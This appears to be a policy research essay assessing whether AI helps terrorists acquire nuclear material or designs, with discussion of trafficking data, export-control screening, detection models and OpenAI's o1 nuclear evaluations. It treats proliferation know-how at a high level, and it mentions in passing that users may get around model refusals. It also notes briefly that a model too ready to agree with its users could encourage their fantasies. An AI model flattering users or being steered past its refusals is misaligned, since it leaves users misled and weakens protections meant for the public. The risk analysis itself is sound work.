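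Police are more likely to catch careless sellers than careful ones, so the known cases may make the market look more amateurish than it is. The IAEA doesn't know how many sales succeed. It describes most traffickers as opportunists with little planning or technical skill, but a few in the past decade seemed better organised and had a record of similar crimes. States also choose what to report. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Reports rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older incidents.

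### Why better messages don't create supply or trust

AI could translate a buyer's messages and search for offers in more languages. But someone has to steal the material before anyone can buy it, so supply depends on security at the places that hold the material.

AI might still help a buyer and a seller find each other. Atomic Archive reports that in December 1994 Czech police seized about 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a group that had hidden it for about six months while looking for a buyer. If the group had searched faster, it might have found one. But the police caught these sellers through an anonymous tip, and a wider search would have given more people the chance to inform on them.

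Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every 100 people who claim to have material, 84 have nothing useful, 15 work with the police and one has the real thing. A group can survive dealing with a swindler but not with the police, so its chance of reaching the genuine seller before being caught is 1 in 16. If AI let the group contact people ten times as fast, that chance would not change, and the group would succeed or get caught sooner.

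To improve those odds, the group would have to tell a real seller from an undercover officer. A fluent message doesn't help, because either could have written it. Ebisawa and his associates met the agent in person and still didn't realize he was undercover. AI may make the problem worse, since swindlers can now produce plausible offers in any language at almost no cost.

The closest test is a trial by Gupta and colleagues, which found no substantial improvement from AI in plans to buy and smuggle nuclear material. Participants never had to persuade a real seller, which is probably harder than writing a plan.

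### How export controls work

Sellers advertise dual-use equipment, which a group might want for making its own fissile material or turning stolen material into a device. The main controls apply when the equipment, or the technical knowledge that goes with it, leaves a country.

In the United States, the exporter or the government first classifies the item by deciding which entry on a control list covers it, if any. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs this system for dual-use goods. If the sale requires a licence, officials consider what the item can do, where it is going, who will use it and for what. They can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse.

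An item that is not on a control list may still need an export licence. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, by Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues, sets out the questions that a British university asks about its research. Staff first ask whether any material, technology, software or information is leaving the country, and then whether they know or suspect that anyone involved intends to use it for military purposes or weapons of mass destruction. If so, controls apply whether or not the item is listed. Staff next check the control lists and any sanctions, and then whether an exemption covers the work, for example because it is basic research.

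A seller has to consider whether the customer is suspicious, as well as what the product is. A company that makes specialised machines usually knows which industries buy them and why. It can ask an unfamiliar customer about its business, refuse the order or alert the authorities. A government reviewing a licence can also draw on intelligence that the company doesn't have.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to have effective laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear weapons, but some states enforce theirs much better than others. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Illicit Trade* names Iran, North Korea and Syria among the countries that have sought nuclear technology on the black market, and says that non-state actors seek it too. A terrorist group would usually have less money than a state and no national industry that could plausibly need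 the goods.

### Which purchasing tasks AI could speed up

Buying specialised equipment involves a lot of ordinary office work. A language model can translate letters, summarise product specifications, compare quotations and draft forms, and an agent can keep track of orders with little supervision. A group with no business experience would benefit most. It might also need fewer members, which would reduce the risk of someone informing on it.

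Suppliers and officials usually refuse a sale because of who the customer is or what the equipment is for. A well-written letter may remove one reason for doubt, but it doesn't give the group a factory or a believable need for the equipment. Governments publish the control lists, so a model that explains them isn't revealing anything secret.

Experts have studied AI and nuclear supply chains, but mostly to address threats other than covert buying. Lackner and Zarka (2025), in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, drew on a January 2025 workshop of 23 experts held by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. They mainly worry that someone might get counterfeit or sabotaged parts into a nuclear facility. They cite a 1990 US government study in which more than 60 percent of the country's operating nuclear plants had, or suspected they had, counterfeit or substandard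 parts. Most such parts are dangerous only because they are badly made, but an attacker could plant one to cause an accident or to help attack a shipment of nuclear material, and only the attack on a shipment could bring a group closer to a bomb.

Lackner and Zarka expected AI mainly to "upgrade" familiar kinds of attack, for instance through forgery and impersonation that make a malicious supplier look trustworthy. They thought the models of early 2025 were unlikely to make substantially new kinds of attack possible. Some of this applies to purchasing, because a false customer also has to look trustworthy. The customer's deception is easier in one respect, since a manufacturer cannot test a customer's intentions the way a plant can test a suspect part.

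No published case shows a non-state group using AI to buy nuclear material or controlled nuclear equipment, but this is only weak evidence that none has tried. Ebisawa's dealings ended with his arrest in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Reuters mentions no AI in its account of the two Georgian cases of 2026, the attempted uranium sale and an earlier attempt to buy $3 million worth of uranium, but police seldom publish how suspects wrote their messages.

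### Using AI to detect illicit trade

Governments and companies can also use AI to look for suspicious purchases. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, an article in Arms Control Today, Pan and Cheng (2025) call a cheap model that runs on a group's own computers "the perfect assistant" for acquiring weapons of mass destruction, because no company can see what the group asks it. But they think AI could help exporters recognise controlled items and investigate customers, search far more transaction records than people could read, and help customs officers identify sensitive goods from images. Toshiba already uses machine learning to compare customers' names with export control lists.

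Most of these uses are still proposals without measured results. The best evidence on trade records comes from a two-year pilot that predates today's large language models. *Signals in the Noise* describes how the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies applied machine learning to public records. Their methods found 50 new leads in more than four million records and helped identify twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier manual work had. During the project, the US government added at least ten of the companies and people they had identified to an export control list. These listings are better evidence than the number of leads because officials had reached their own judgement.

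The project looked for networks that trade in nuclear goods, and such networks leave many records. A terrorist group that bought a few items once would leave few records, and each purchase might look like a normal sale. There would also be almost no past terrorist purchases to train the software on.

Searching for anything unusual doesn't require past examples, but it produces a lot of false alarms because unusual shipments are often legal. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, tried this for a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The system flagged 1,288 of 100,000 trade records for customs officers to review, for reasons such as an odd price or a vague description. At that rate, four million records would produce more than 50,000 shipments to review.

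AI has had mixed results in screening individual items. Alotaibi and colleagues asked language models whether export controls applied to 50 British research projects and compared the answers with a university compliance officer's. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, agreed with the officer about 73 percent of the time, and giving it the official control list did not help. Newer models would probably do better. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a few sample items. The model combined rules from different parts of the regulations and identified an advanced computer board from a photograph alone. But it sometimes used hints in the wording of the questions, and the test was too small to give an error rate.

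IAPS argues that officials cannot accept any mistakes in classification, and that checking a model's answer takes as much work as classifying the item from scratch, so a model would save labour only once it was at least as reliable as a licensing officer. That standard is right for a model that makes the decision itself. A less reliable model could still be useful as a second check on sales that staff were about to approve, because a person would make the final decision and a false alarm would only take up some time.

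Detection may also improve too slowly. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, compare the two sides in a simple model. (This is David Allison of Yale, not the Harvard scholar who debated Levi.) They write P(t) for the ability to hide a nuclear programme at time t and D(t) for the ability to detect one. The hider's relative advantage is

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

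In the model, P (the ability to hide) starts at 20 and D (the ability to detect) at 50, so the index, P minus D, starts at −30, in the detectors' favour. AI improves P steadily, while D jumps only occasionally, because governments have tended to upgrade detection after a crisis. Suppose, using simpler numbers than the paper's, that P rises by 8 a year and D stays at 50 until it jumps to 70 in the fifth year. The index reaches +2 after four years, giving hiders the advantage, then falls to −10 a year later. The starting values are assumptions, and the model is about states that run whole weapons programmes. A terrorist group trying to buy a few items might escape notice even when D is well above P, or might be caught by one suspicious salesperson when D is lower.

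Pan and Cheng want to give AI companies a financial reason to speed up detection. They propose a global tax on AI products based on how much each could add to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A company could offset part of the tax by funding nonproliferation work or building detection tools. They compare the tax to charging factories for pollution, since the public bears a risk that the product's price doesn't reflect.

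The tax would be hard to set because nobody can measure nuclear risk the way they measure carbon dioxide emissions. Pan and Cheng acknowledge that the risks may not be quantifiable in this way. The tax would also be hard to collect on open models, which anyone can copy and modify. Rewarding detection tools looks more practical, since a government can test whether a tool finds known illicit shipments without first agreeing on how dangerous a chatbot is.

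## Could AI let a group make fissile material instead of stealing it?

A group that could make its own highly enriched uranium or plutonium would not have to steal it from a guarded site or trust a black-market seller. Most analysts rule out a group producing its own material. The National Academies define an improvised nuclear device as one built from diverted or stolen material. Bunn's model of an attack includes routes for theft, purchase and a gift from a state, but none for production. If AI made production feasible for a group, the main reason for treating the material as the bottleneck would disappear.

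Successful production would also be worse than a successful theft, because a group with a working plant could keep producing material, while a thief gets a fixed amount. An owner may notice a theft and raise the alarm, but production would leave nothing missing from anyone's records.

### Why production has been the work of states

To enrich uranium, a group would need a supply of natural uranium, a plant, and trained people to build, run and repair it. Making plutonium would also take a reactor. A few people might be able to design a device, but a production plant would need a larger staff working in one place for years. The group would have to pay these people, supply them and keep them quiet.

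The parts of such a project also depend on one another. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* describes nuclear weapons programmes as large technical systems in which many tasks at different sites have to fit together. A programme that changes how it makes its material may have to reorganise much of the rest.

Production is also harder to hide than assembly. Allison and Herzog note that making either material gives off detectable emissions or requires large, visible facilities, whereas the final assembly of a weapon can be done in a small laboratory. Inspectors have therefore concentrated on production for decades. Heat can also reveal a plant. According to Montgomery, it probably helped analysts find Kangson, a secret North Korean enrichment site.

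Traces help only if somebody notices them, and inspectors have missed large ones. They largely overlooked Iraq's secret programme until 1991, and Iran's undeclared facilities came to light only in 2002. Both governments controlled their own territory, however, and inspectors went mainly to sites that governments had declared. A terrorist group, by contrast, usually operates in a country whose police can search any building they suspect.

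Aum Shinrikyo, with its failed attempts at mining, never got past the first requirement, a supply of uranium.

### The experts who fear secret enrichment

For their November 2025 study, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 senior specialists in nuclear security and technology, including the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and a former head of the agency that runs the American weapons complex. Several raised serious concerns about the use of AI with advanced manufacturing for secret enrichment. The interviewees also stressed how difficult it is to create and sustain a nuclear weapons enterprise.

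Part of the concern has nothing to do with AI. Enrichment technology now costs less, uses less energy and leaves fewer traces than it once did. One interviewee pointed out that a power reactor needs far more enrichment each year than a single weapon does, so a plant much too small for commercial use might be large enough to produce the material for a bomb.

AI might help people find and understand known methods, or discover new ones. It might put into words some of the practical knowledge that specialists usually pass on in person. It could also speed up research by identifying dead ends before anyone spends months on them.

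The argument about size is a good one, because a secret programme needs much less than a commercial enrichment plant. But even a plant that is tiny by commercial standards can be far beyond a terrorist group's abilities. All the small secret plants known so far have belonged to governments.

The possibility that AI could discover a new method is harder to dismiss than it was a few years ago. Allison and Herzog cite research in which models produced new proofs and chemical reaction mechanisms, and models have improved a great deal since. But unlike a proof, which a computer can check, an industrial process has to work with real materials in a real plant. A group without laboratories could not test an AI system's suggestions, as a state with laboratories could, so it would have no way to tell which were any good.

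Shaw and colleagues present the range of answers they heard, not a consensus, and do not count how many people held each view. None of their six interview questions was specifically about terrorists. They explicitly set aside whether AI helps groups with little capability, because they were more interested in how new technology might endanger existing nuclear forces. The study therefore shows that well-informed people take secret enrichment seriously, but not how likely they think a terrorist group is to manage it.

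Shaw and colleagues identify another danger, even if AI mainly helps states. If many more people could enrich uranium, investigators tracing the material used in an explosion would have more possible sources to consider, so a government might feel safer helping a group.

### The Allison and Herzog model

Allison and Herzog tried to estimate how AI might affect secret nuclear programmes. Their index, RAI, is the ability to hide a programme (P, which starts at 20) minus the ability to detect one (D, which starts at 50), so a negative value favours the detectors. P rises quickly before levelling off at a ceiling of 120:

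P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the number of years since 2025 and g is the growth rate. The ceiling represents limits that better advice can't remove, such as how much material a plant can process.

There are three scenarios for g. In "Limited AI", P at first doubles about every three years, and AI models level off at roughly the ability of a capable graduate student, which no longer looks likely. In "Disruptive AI", P doubles about every 25 months, the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4 and o3. In "Transformative AI", P doubles about every seven months, as AI agents help build better successors. D rises by only 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh.

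The index determines the chance that a secret programme is detected:

Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

If the detectors lead by 10 points, this gives a 98 percent chance of detection. If the two sides are level, the chance is 55 percent, and if the hiders lead by 10, it is 12 percent. It never falls below 10 percent, because Allison and Herzog assume that any programme might be found by luck or through some remaining trace. (An earlier formula in their paper has the opposite sign, which would make programmes easier to find as hiders improved. The version here fits their argument and their results.)

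Finally, they assume that governments make 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every 20 years. They multiply that rate by the chance of escaping detection and add up the results over ten years to get the expected number of undetected attempts, which they call breakouts.

They also run a version with "opportunism", in which more governments try when the hiders have a large lead, with attempts rising to as much as four times the original rate. Another version adds a "moonshot", a crash programme that improves detection by 32 points in three steps during the first six years.

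| Expected undetected breakouts in ten years | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| With opportunism | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| With a detection moonshot | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| With both | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.40 undetected breakouts in the decade means a 33 percent chance of at least one, and an expected 1.44 means a 76 percent chance.

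The basic results depend almost entirely on how long the hiders are ahead. Because the chance of detection drops steeply around where the two sides are level, each year with the hiders ahead adds about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, to the total. They are ahead for about 3.7 of the ten years in the limited scenario, 5.6 in the disruptive one and 8.9 in the transformative one. Multiplying these by 0.045 gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40, almost exactly the figures in the table.

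Faster AI progress alone therefore can't push the basic figure above 0.45, even if P reached its ceiling immediately. The much higher figure of 1.44 depends on opportunism, an assumption about how governments would react. Allison and Herzog say they chose the values for opportunism for plausibility, without a precedent to go on.

The same reasoning explains why the moonshot does so little in the fastest scenario. It delays the point at which the hiders overtake the detectors from about 13 months to about 17, and the hiders then stay ahead for the rest of the decade. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI improves that fast, governments would gain more from controlling the technology or reducing states' reasons to want a bomb than from better detection.

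### How far the model applies to terrorists

Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast, and they chose nearly all its inputs themselves. Nobody has measured the ability to hide a nuclear programme on a scale from 0 to 120. Their growth rates come from the general pace of technology, and there is no evidence that hiding a programme becomes twice as easy whenever AI becomes twice as capable.

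Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Allison and Herzog set the steepness of the detection curve to match the IAEA's target of a roughly 90 percent chance of detection, but with the detectors 30 points ahead, the formula makes detection practically certain. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but their formula gives a reduction of only about 6 percent.

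The estimated rate of attempts is based only on states. Allison and Herzog count about ten technically advanced countries that could build a weapon but haven't, and give each a 0.5 percent chance of starting a secret programme in any year, or about 0.05 programmes a year in total. As a check, they count the secret programmes discovered since 1991, none of which belonged to a terrorist group. Leaving out two that began before 1991, the rate is 0.06 a year, close to their estimate.

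A bigger problem with applying the model to terrorists is that it counts every undetected attempt as a success. That is a reasonable simplification for a country with reactors, engineers and a large budget, which could probably succeed if no one stopped it. But a small group might go undetected for ten years because it made too little progress for anyone to notice.

The ceiling of 120 also assumes a state's resources. It is about twice the level that detection reaches without a moonshot, so physical limits slow the hiders only after they are far ahead. If a terrorist group's lack of buildings, equipment and uranium set its ceiling at 45, the detectors would always be ahead, and even the fastest scenario would give fewer than 0.01 expected breakouts instead of 0.40. For such a group, the pace of AI progress would hardly matter unless AI also raised the ceiling.

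Other specialists have also concentrated on states. In March 2026 Matthew Bunn, who has spent much of his career on nuclear terrorism, joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's panel *Technology and the Bomb* (2026). The organisers asked whether new technologies would make it easier for states to build a bomb.

### When stolen plans slowed programmes down

Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, doubts that new technology will make much difference even to states. He divides its spread into four stages. People first gain access to a technology (diffusion), then put it to regular use (adoption), then fit it into their existing systems (integration). Finally, other countries respond with measures such as arms control, confidence building and stronger norms (stabilisation). Montgomery thinks most of the difficulty comes after the first stage, which is the one that warnings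 about new technology tend to focus on.

Montgomery's main example is the network run by A.Q. Khan, who stole enrichment plans from the European company Urenco for Pakistan's programme. The network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues that on balance it slowed weapons programmes down, although a network often described as a supermarket for nuclear technology might be expected to speed them up.

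The stolen plans were incomplete and inaccurate, did not explain the designers' choices, and were for a design Urenco had already abandoned. Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp of MIT that Pakistan's machines took six years to develop, compared with an average of two for countries that designed simpler ones themselves. Libya and Iran inherited the same problems, along with used and broken parts. By Khan's own account, neither had the facilities, skilled workers or expertise the work required.

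The network also made its customers easier to catch, because they all used the same parts and investigators knew what to look for. American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. In 2003 they intercepted a cargo whose parts they had tracked from the factory.

Montgomery's example shows that people who buy a shortcut because they lack skills and industry may be badly placed to use it. That applies even more to a terrorist group than to Libya. But the example doesn't show that such help is harmless. Pakistan built nuclear weapons. North Korea chose a better design than Iran and Libya had and moved quickly to make the parts at home, which has probably enlarged its arsenal, although its first test in 2006 used plutonium.

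Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from the hardware in Montgomery's cases because it is cheap, available everywhere and improving quickly, and because most countries already have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the army's drone operations. They also expect AI to provide practical knowledge that the stolen plans lacked and, combined with new manufacturing methods, to help states avoid controlled suppliers.

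This is a good answer on access and at least a partial one on adoption. Unlike a stolen plan alone, an AI model can suggest why a designer might have made a choice and adapt the plan to what the user has. Montgomery's essay treats AI mainly as a tool for detecting secret programmes and does not consider this kind of help.

The reply is weaker on integration. Ukraine's drone racers were flying ready-made or easily assembled machines for an army that wanted them, whereas a terrorist group might have members who are excellent with AI but no factory where they could apply its advice. An AI model also can't prevent investigators in other countries from noticing a programme and acting against it.

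### What 3D printing adds

Allison and Herzog, along with several of Shaw's interviewees, worry about AI combined with 3D printing (additive manufacturing), which builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. In the worst case, a programme could download files and print the parts of a production plant instead of buying them from suppliers who might ask questions.

This concern is older than today's AI models. In 2017 the US National Nuclear Security Administration warned that improvements in 3D printing could "create new and worrisome pathways to nuclear weapons", according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019). A 2018 workshop held by the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, found the risks "mostly theoretical at this point".

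Montgomery later wrote that he knew of no evidence that 3D printing had increased the risk of states or terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. He thinks printers could make some components of a production plant but cannot yet make the core of a weapon. Large parts are difficult to print, printing is slow, and people still have to do some work by hand before and after. Engineers also know less about how printed parts behave than about how conventionally made parts do.

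AI could help with some of this, for example by preparing files or predicting where a part will fail. That might make printing useful to a state that already has engineers to test the parts. It would help less for a group that had to buy the printer and materials, learn to use them, and then assemble and run all the printed parts.

Printing may help a programme avoid one kind of supplier, but it would also create new evidence. The files can give the programme away if somebody intercepts them, and some of the materials are already under export controls, which governments are trying to keep up to date, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A plant full of printed machines would also give off as much heat as one full of ordinary machines, so printing wouldn't hide it.

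### What a group would need to succeed

A terrorist group would first need somewhere to put a plant. If it hid one in a country whose government opposed it, a suspicious neighbour or a worker who changed sides could end the project at any point in the years it took. A group that openly governs territory, as the Islamic State did in Mosul, has buildings, workers and tax revenue, but its enemies know where it is and can attack it.

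The plant would be safest in a country whose government knew about it and tolerated it. But if that government had fissile material, it could simply give the group some, and the group would not need a plant. Production would make more sense if the government had no material, or if it feared that investigators would trace its material after an attack. In either case, the project would look more like a secret state programme than a terrorist workshop, and the Allison and Herzog model would fit it better.

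In *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor*, a RAND Corporation study of past cases, Daly, Parachini and Rosenau concluded that even large resources and sanctuary from a state don't guarantee that a group will obtain nuclear weapons or material. The Aum cult had considerable wealth, but its complex engineering projects failed. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the failure to fantastical thinking, ideological restrictions and erratic leadership.

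AI might help with the first of these by pointing out that a plan is unrealistic, if the leaders were willing to listen. It can't make an erratic leader stick to one plan for five years. A model that too readily agreed with its users might make things worse by encouraging the fantasies.

AI's largest effect could be to reduce the number of specialists a group needs. If a few people with AI agents could do work that once took dozens of engineers, the group would have fewer salaries to pay and fewer people who might reveal the plan. It would still need uranium, equipment, a site and people to do the physical work. Early signs of such a change would probably appear in ordinary industry, because companies have a strong incentive to cut staff. If tiny firms began using AI to build and run complex processing plants that had always needed large teams, the argument that a terrorist group is unlikely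 to produce its own fissile material would be much weaker.

Until then, AI could even reduce the danger by leading groups to try production. In Bunn's example, an attempt has a 0.20 chance of obtaining material by theft, purchase or a gift. Suppose that AI persuaded one group in ten to try production instead, and that production had a 0.01 chance of working (both numbers are invented). The average chance would fall to 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.18. Groups that would otherwise have tried nothing would add to the risk, but only slightly at those odds. A group might also give up on production after a year or two and go back to looking for material to steal.

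## Does AI supply the design knowledge a group would lack?

A group with fissile material would still need a design that suited it. Design looks like the stage where AI could help most, because the work is largely reading, calculating and checking. But how much a model adds depends on what the group could do without one, and people were designing nuclear weapons from public sources long before language models existed.

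### Two designs from public sources

In spring 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965. All three had recently finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The laboratory named the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of how many more countries, and which ones, would acquire nuclear weapons.

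The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American documents, describes how the laboratory kept secrets from leaking into the test. The three men could ask for unclassified computing and technical help, but they communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because they might have learned from a weapon designer's raised eyebrow that they were on the wrong track. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it went on until April 1967 and took about three person-years.

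James Frank, the Livermore weapon designer who edited the project's report, told officials that the experiment had succeeded. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling the team that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". A State Department notice called the design workable.

John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, did a similar task alone and handed in his paper in 1976. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised him, gave him no classified information and graded the paper an A. Phillips, who called himself a below-average student, wanted to show that almost any intelligent person could do the same, so that the government would guard its plutonium better. When newspapers reported the story, someone from the Pakistani embassy asked for the design, and Phillips refused and went to the FBI. Lange writes in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in Princeton's alumni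 magazine, that Einstein and Oppenheimer had said in the 1940s that there were no real nuclear secrets, but that the public believed it only when a student turned in a term paper.

### What a paper design leaves unproven

Nobody built either device, so nobody knows whether either would have worked. Dyson later wrote that Phillips's sketch was much too rough for that question to have a meaning. Dyson was frightened by how quickly Phillips, at twenty, had collected the information.

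The Livermore design was far more detailed, but the verdict on it is less clear than Frank's remark suggests. Two of the laboratory's scientists reviewed it in 1967 using computer codes that the three physicists did not have, and got results that disagreed with some of the physicists' figures. The reviewers wrote that confidence in the predicted size of the explosion seemed unwarranted. Censors have blacked out most of the review, so outsiders can't tell how large the disagreement was. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that the declassified report doesn't show that anyone except the three physicists expected the design to work as planned. He suspects that it would have produced a much smaller explosion than they intended, if any, though he calls this a hunch. He thinks the evidence doesn't support citing the experiment as proof that design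 is easy.

Frank and Wellerstein could both be right, since a device might make a large explosion without making the predicted one. But the three physicists had no way to find out whether their design would work. They learned how it had fared only when Frank took them aside after their last briefing. Wellerstein thinks that confidence in a design, more than the design itself, has been the hardest thing to get since the Manhattan Project. American and Soviet designers got that confidence from a long series of test explosions, which they used to correct their equations. A terrorist group would have no such test results, and people without experience may be unable to tell a design that would fail from one that would work.

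The experiment is also an imperfect guide to what terrorists could do, because Livermore was studying countries. The rules called for a militarily significant weapon, and the three physicists chose a harder type than they needed because it interested them more. Terrorists could accept a smaller explosion, a less ambitious design and more doubt about the result, so their task would be easier in those respects.

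In other respects the physicists had an easier task than a terrorist group would. They were in the top quarter of new American physics PhDs, and when an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. They had salaries, a technical library, computers and no reason to hide. They also didn't have to obtain any material. The project's cost estimate assumed plants with several hundred staff, and most of the cost was for producing plutonium. Selden, who made a career in weapons work, said after the September 2001 attacks that a terrorist group could certainly build a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

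The two cases show that capable physicists could get a long way from public sources in the 1960s, and that a student could learn the principles in the 1970s. Neither shows that people without their training could produce a sound design, or that anyone working from public sources could know that a design was sound.

### Is there anything left for a model to add?

If the principles were in libraries fifty years ago, a model that explains them today gives a group little that it couldn't have found already. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, acknowledges that basic information on weapon design is public but says that the information and expertise needed for a working weapon are extensive and classified. A model can therefore add very little to what a group could already find, because its developers never had the classified material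 to train it on.

Specialists who advise governments have reached a similar view. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reports on a year-long study that the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded. Bajema and Zarka reviewed the literature, interviewed and surveyed experts on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and held a workshop on what AI might change over the next five to ten years. They describe the present period as one of evolution, and head their nuclear findings "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". In their view, AI would help already capable programmes work faster but would not make nuclear weapons more accessible to newcomers.

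They argue that AI can directly affect only those parts of a weapons programme that someone has turned into data, because AI models need large amounts of relevant and representative data to work properly. Much of biology now exists as data, since companies store and share the genomes of pathogens as files. The most valuable nuclear data are test results, which governments own and keep secret.

People who worry more about AI answer that information can be public without being usable. The Livermore team spent three years largely on finding, understanding and combining published work, and they were unusually good at it. A less able group might have made no progress with the same publications. A model can explain a passage at the reader's level, point out an error in a calculation and answer repeated questions. A library can't do any of this, and a physicist hired to do it might report the group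 to the police.

Some evidence for that kind of help comes from biology. When OpenAI tested its o1 model in 2024, it gave six biologists a week to answer difficult questions on biological threats with the model's help. All six found that the model sped up their searches, and two said it was significantly helpful in providing information they would not have found online, according to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report released with the model. The biologists also caught it inventing details. Beginners would probably gain more than experts from having things explained, but they would catch fewer of the invented details.

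The argument from data has also weakened since Bajema and Zarka made it. It applies better to systems that find patterns in examples than to recent models, which can work out answers nobody has written down, including new mathematical proofs. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden also had no secret data and reasoned from public information. A model that reasons as well as a good young physicist might in principle do the same.

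Such a model would then be in the position they were in in 1967, with a design and no way to tell whether it was right. Only a few government laboratories hold the codes and test records needed to check a weapon design. Frank said in his briefings that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer knowledge and understanding. Weapons laboratories have each new proposal reviewed by senior colleagues who have seen designs fail. A model can criticise a proposal too, but it lacks that experience, and a group could not easily tell its good objections from its bad ones.

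The strongest case for AI is therefore that it could help a group reach the level that the Livermore team reached. To go further and have justified confidence in a design, the group would need evidence that public models have never had.

The danger AI adds also depends on which groups it helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group with a trained physicist has a 0.5 chance of producing a sound design and a 0.003 chance of completing all the other stages. Its overall chance of success is 1,500 in a million. AI raises its chance at design to 0.6, and its overall chance to 1,800 in a million. A second group has no physicist and is weaker at the other stages too, with a 0.02 chance at design and a 0.0001 chance at everything else, or 2 in a million overall. AI raises its chance at design tenfold, to 0.2, and its overall chance to 20 in a million. The first group's improvement is proportionally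 much smaller, but it adds about 17 times as much to the danger. There would have to be at least 17 groups of beginners for every trained group before AI's help to beginners added more danger in total.

### How OpenAI tested o1

OpenAI's first policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats into a single category and graded each model's risk from low to critical. A year later, the company's system card for o1 described in detail a three-part nuclear evaluation of the model.

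In the first, nine specialists with government or industry experience had long conversations with a version of the model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. They tested whether it could help with the steps of making a nuclear or radiological weapon, and rated each conversation on OpenAI's scale. The final ratings for the 42 conversations were 32 low risk and 10 medium. Four were first rated high, but other experts reviewed those ratings and lowered them.

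In that review, more experts checked a conversation only if the first expert had rated it high or above, so they could correct a false alarm but not a danger that the first expert had missed. This is a sensible way to save experts' time, but it may make the final count look more reassuring than if they had checked every conversation.

The second part had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing subjects relevant to the spread of weapons. The released version of o1 did 20 percent better than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. The third part had 87 harder questions, intended to require expert or tacit knowledge, and o1 got 70 percent of them right. Scores rose a good deal from GPT-4o to o1-preview, an early version of o1, and then stayed level.

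The 70 percent score is hard to interpret. OpenAI gave a single score for the whole harder set, which covered improvised nuclear devices along with other topics such as the sabotage of power plants and the misuse of medical radiation sources. It also gave no score for human experts to compare with the model's. It did so for a comparable set of biology questions in the same card, where the median expert scored 57 percent and a consensus of experts 80 percent. Multiple-choice questions also test whether a model recognises a right answer, while a designer has to produce one.

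OpenAI concluded that the released model could not meaningfully assist anyone in developing nuclear or radiological weapons and rated its risk as low, partly because it refused all the requests that had led to medium or high ratings. The unrestricted version's ratings, about a quarter of which were medium, are a better guide to the risk from a user who gets around the refusals.

None of the three parts measured uplift, because nobody attempted the same tasks without the model. Gupta and colleagues' trial included a comparison with ordinary search, but its nuclear exercise covered acquisition and transport, not design.

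OpenAI also acknowledged that it had used no classified information, which limited its ability to assess certain steps in making a weapon. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the US Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories. The result is two years old, and OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

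### A risk that OpenAI researches but does not track

Later OpenAI documents give less information about nuclear risk by itself. The *o3-mini system card* gave the model a single rating of medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats combined, so readers can't tell from that rating whether the nuclear risk was medium or low.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and moved nuclear and radiological threats from its "Tracked Categories" to its "Research Categories". OpenAI measures tracked threats before each major release and prepares safeguards against them in advance. Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself remained Tracked Categories. For nuclear and radiological threats, OpenAI said it would keep studying how the harm might occur and how to measure it, but it set no threshold that would automatically trigger stronger safeguards.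 It still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, and tests whether they do.

A risk has to meet five conditions for OpenAI to track it:

1. There is a plausible route by which AI could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. Somebody can measure the relevant abilities.
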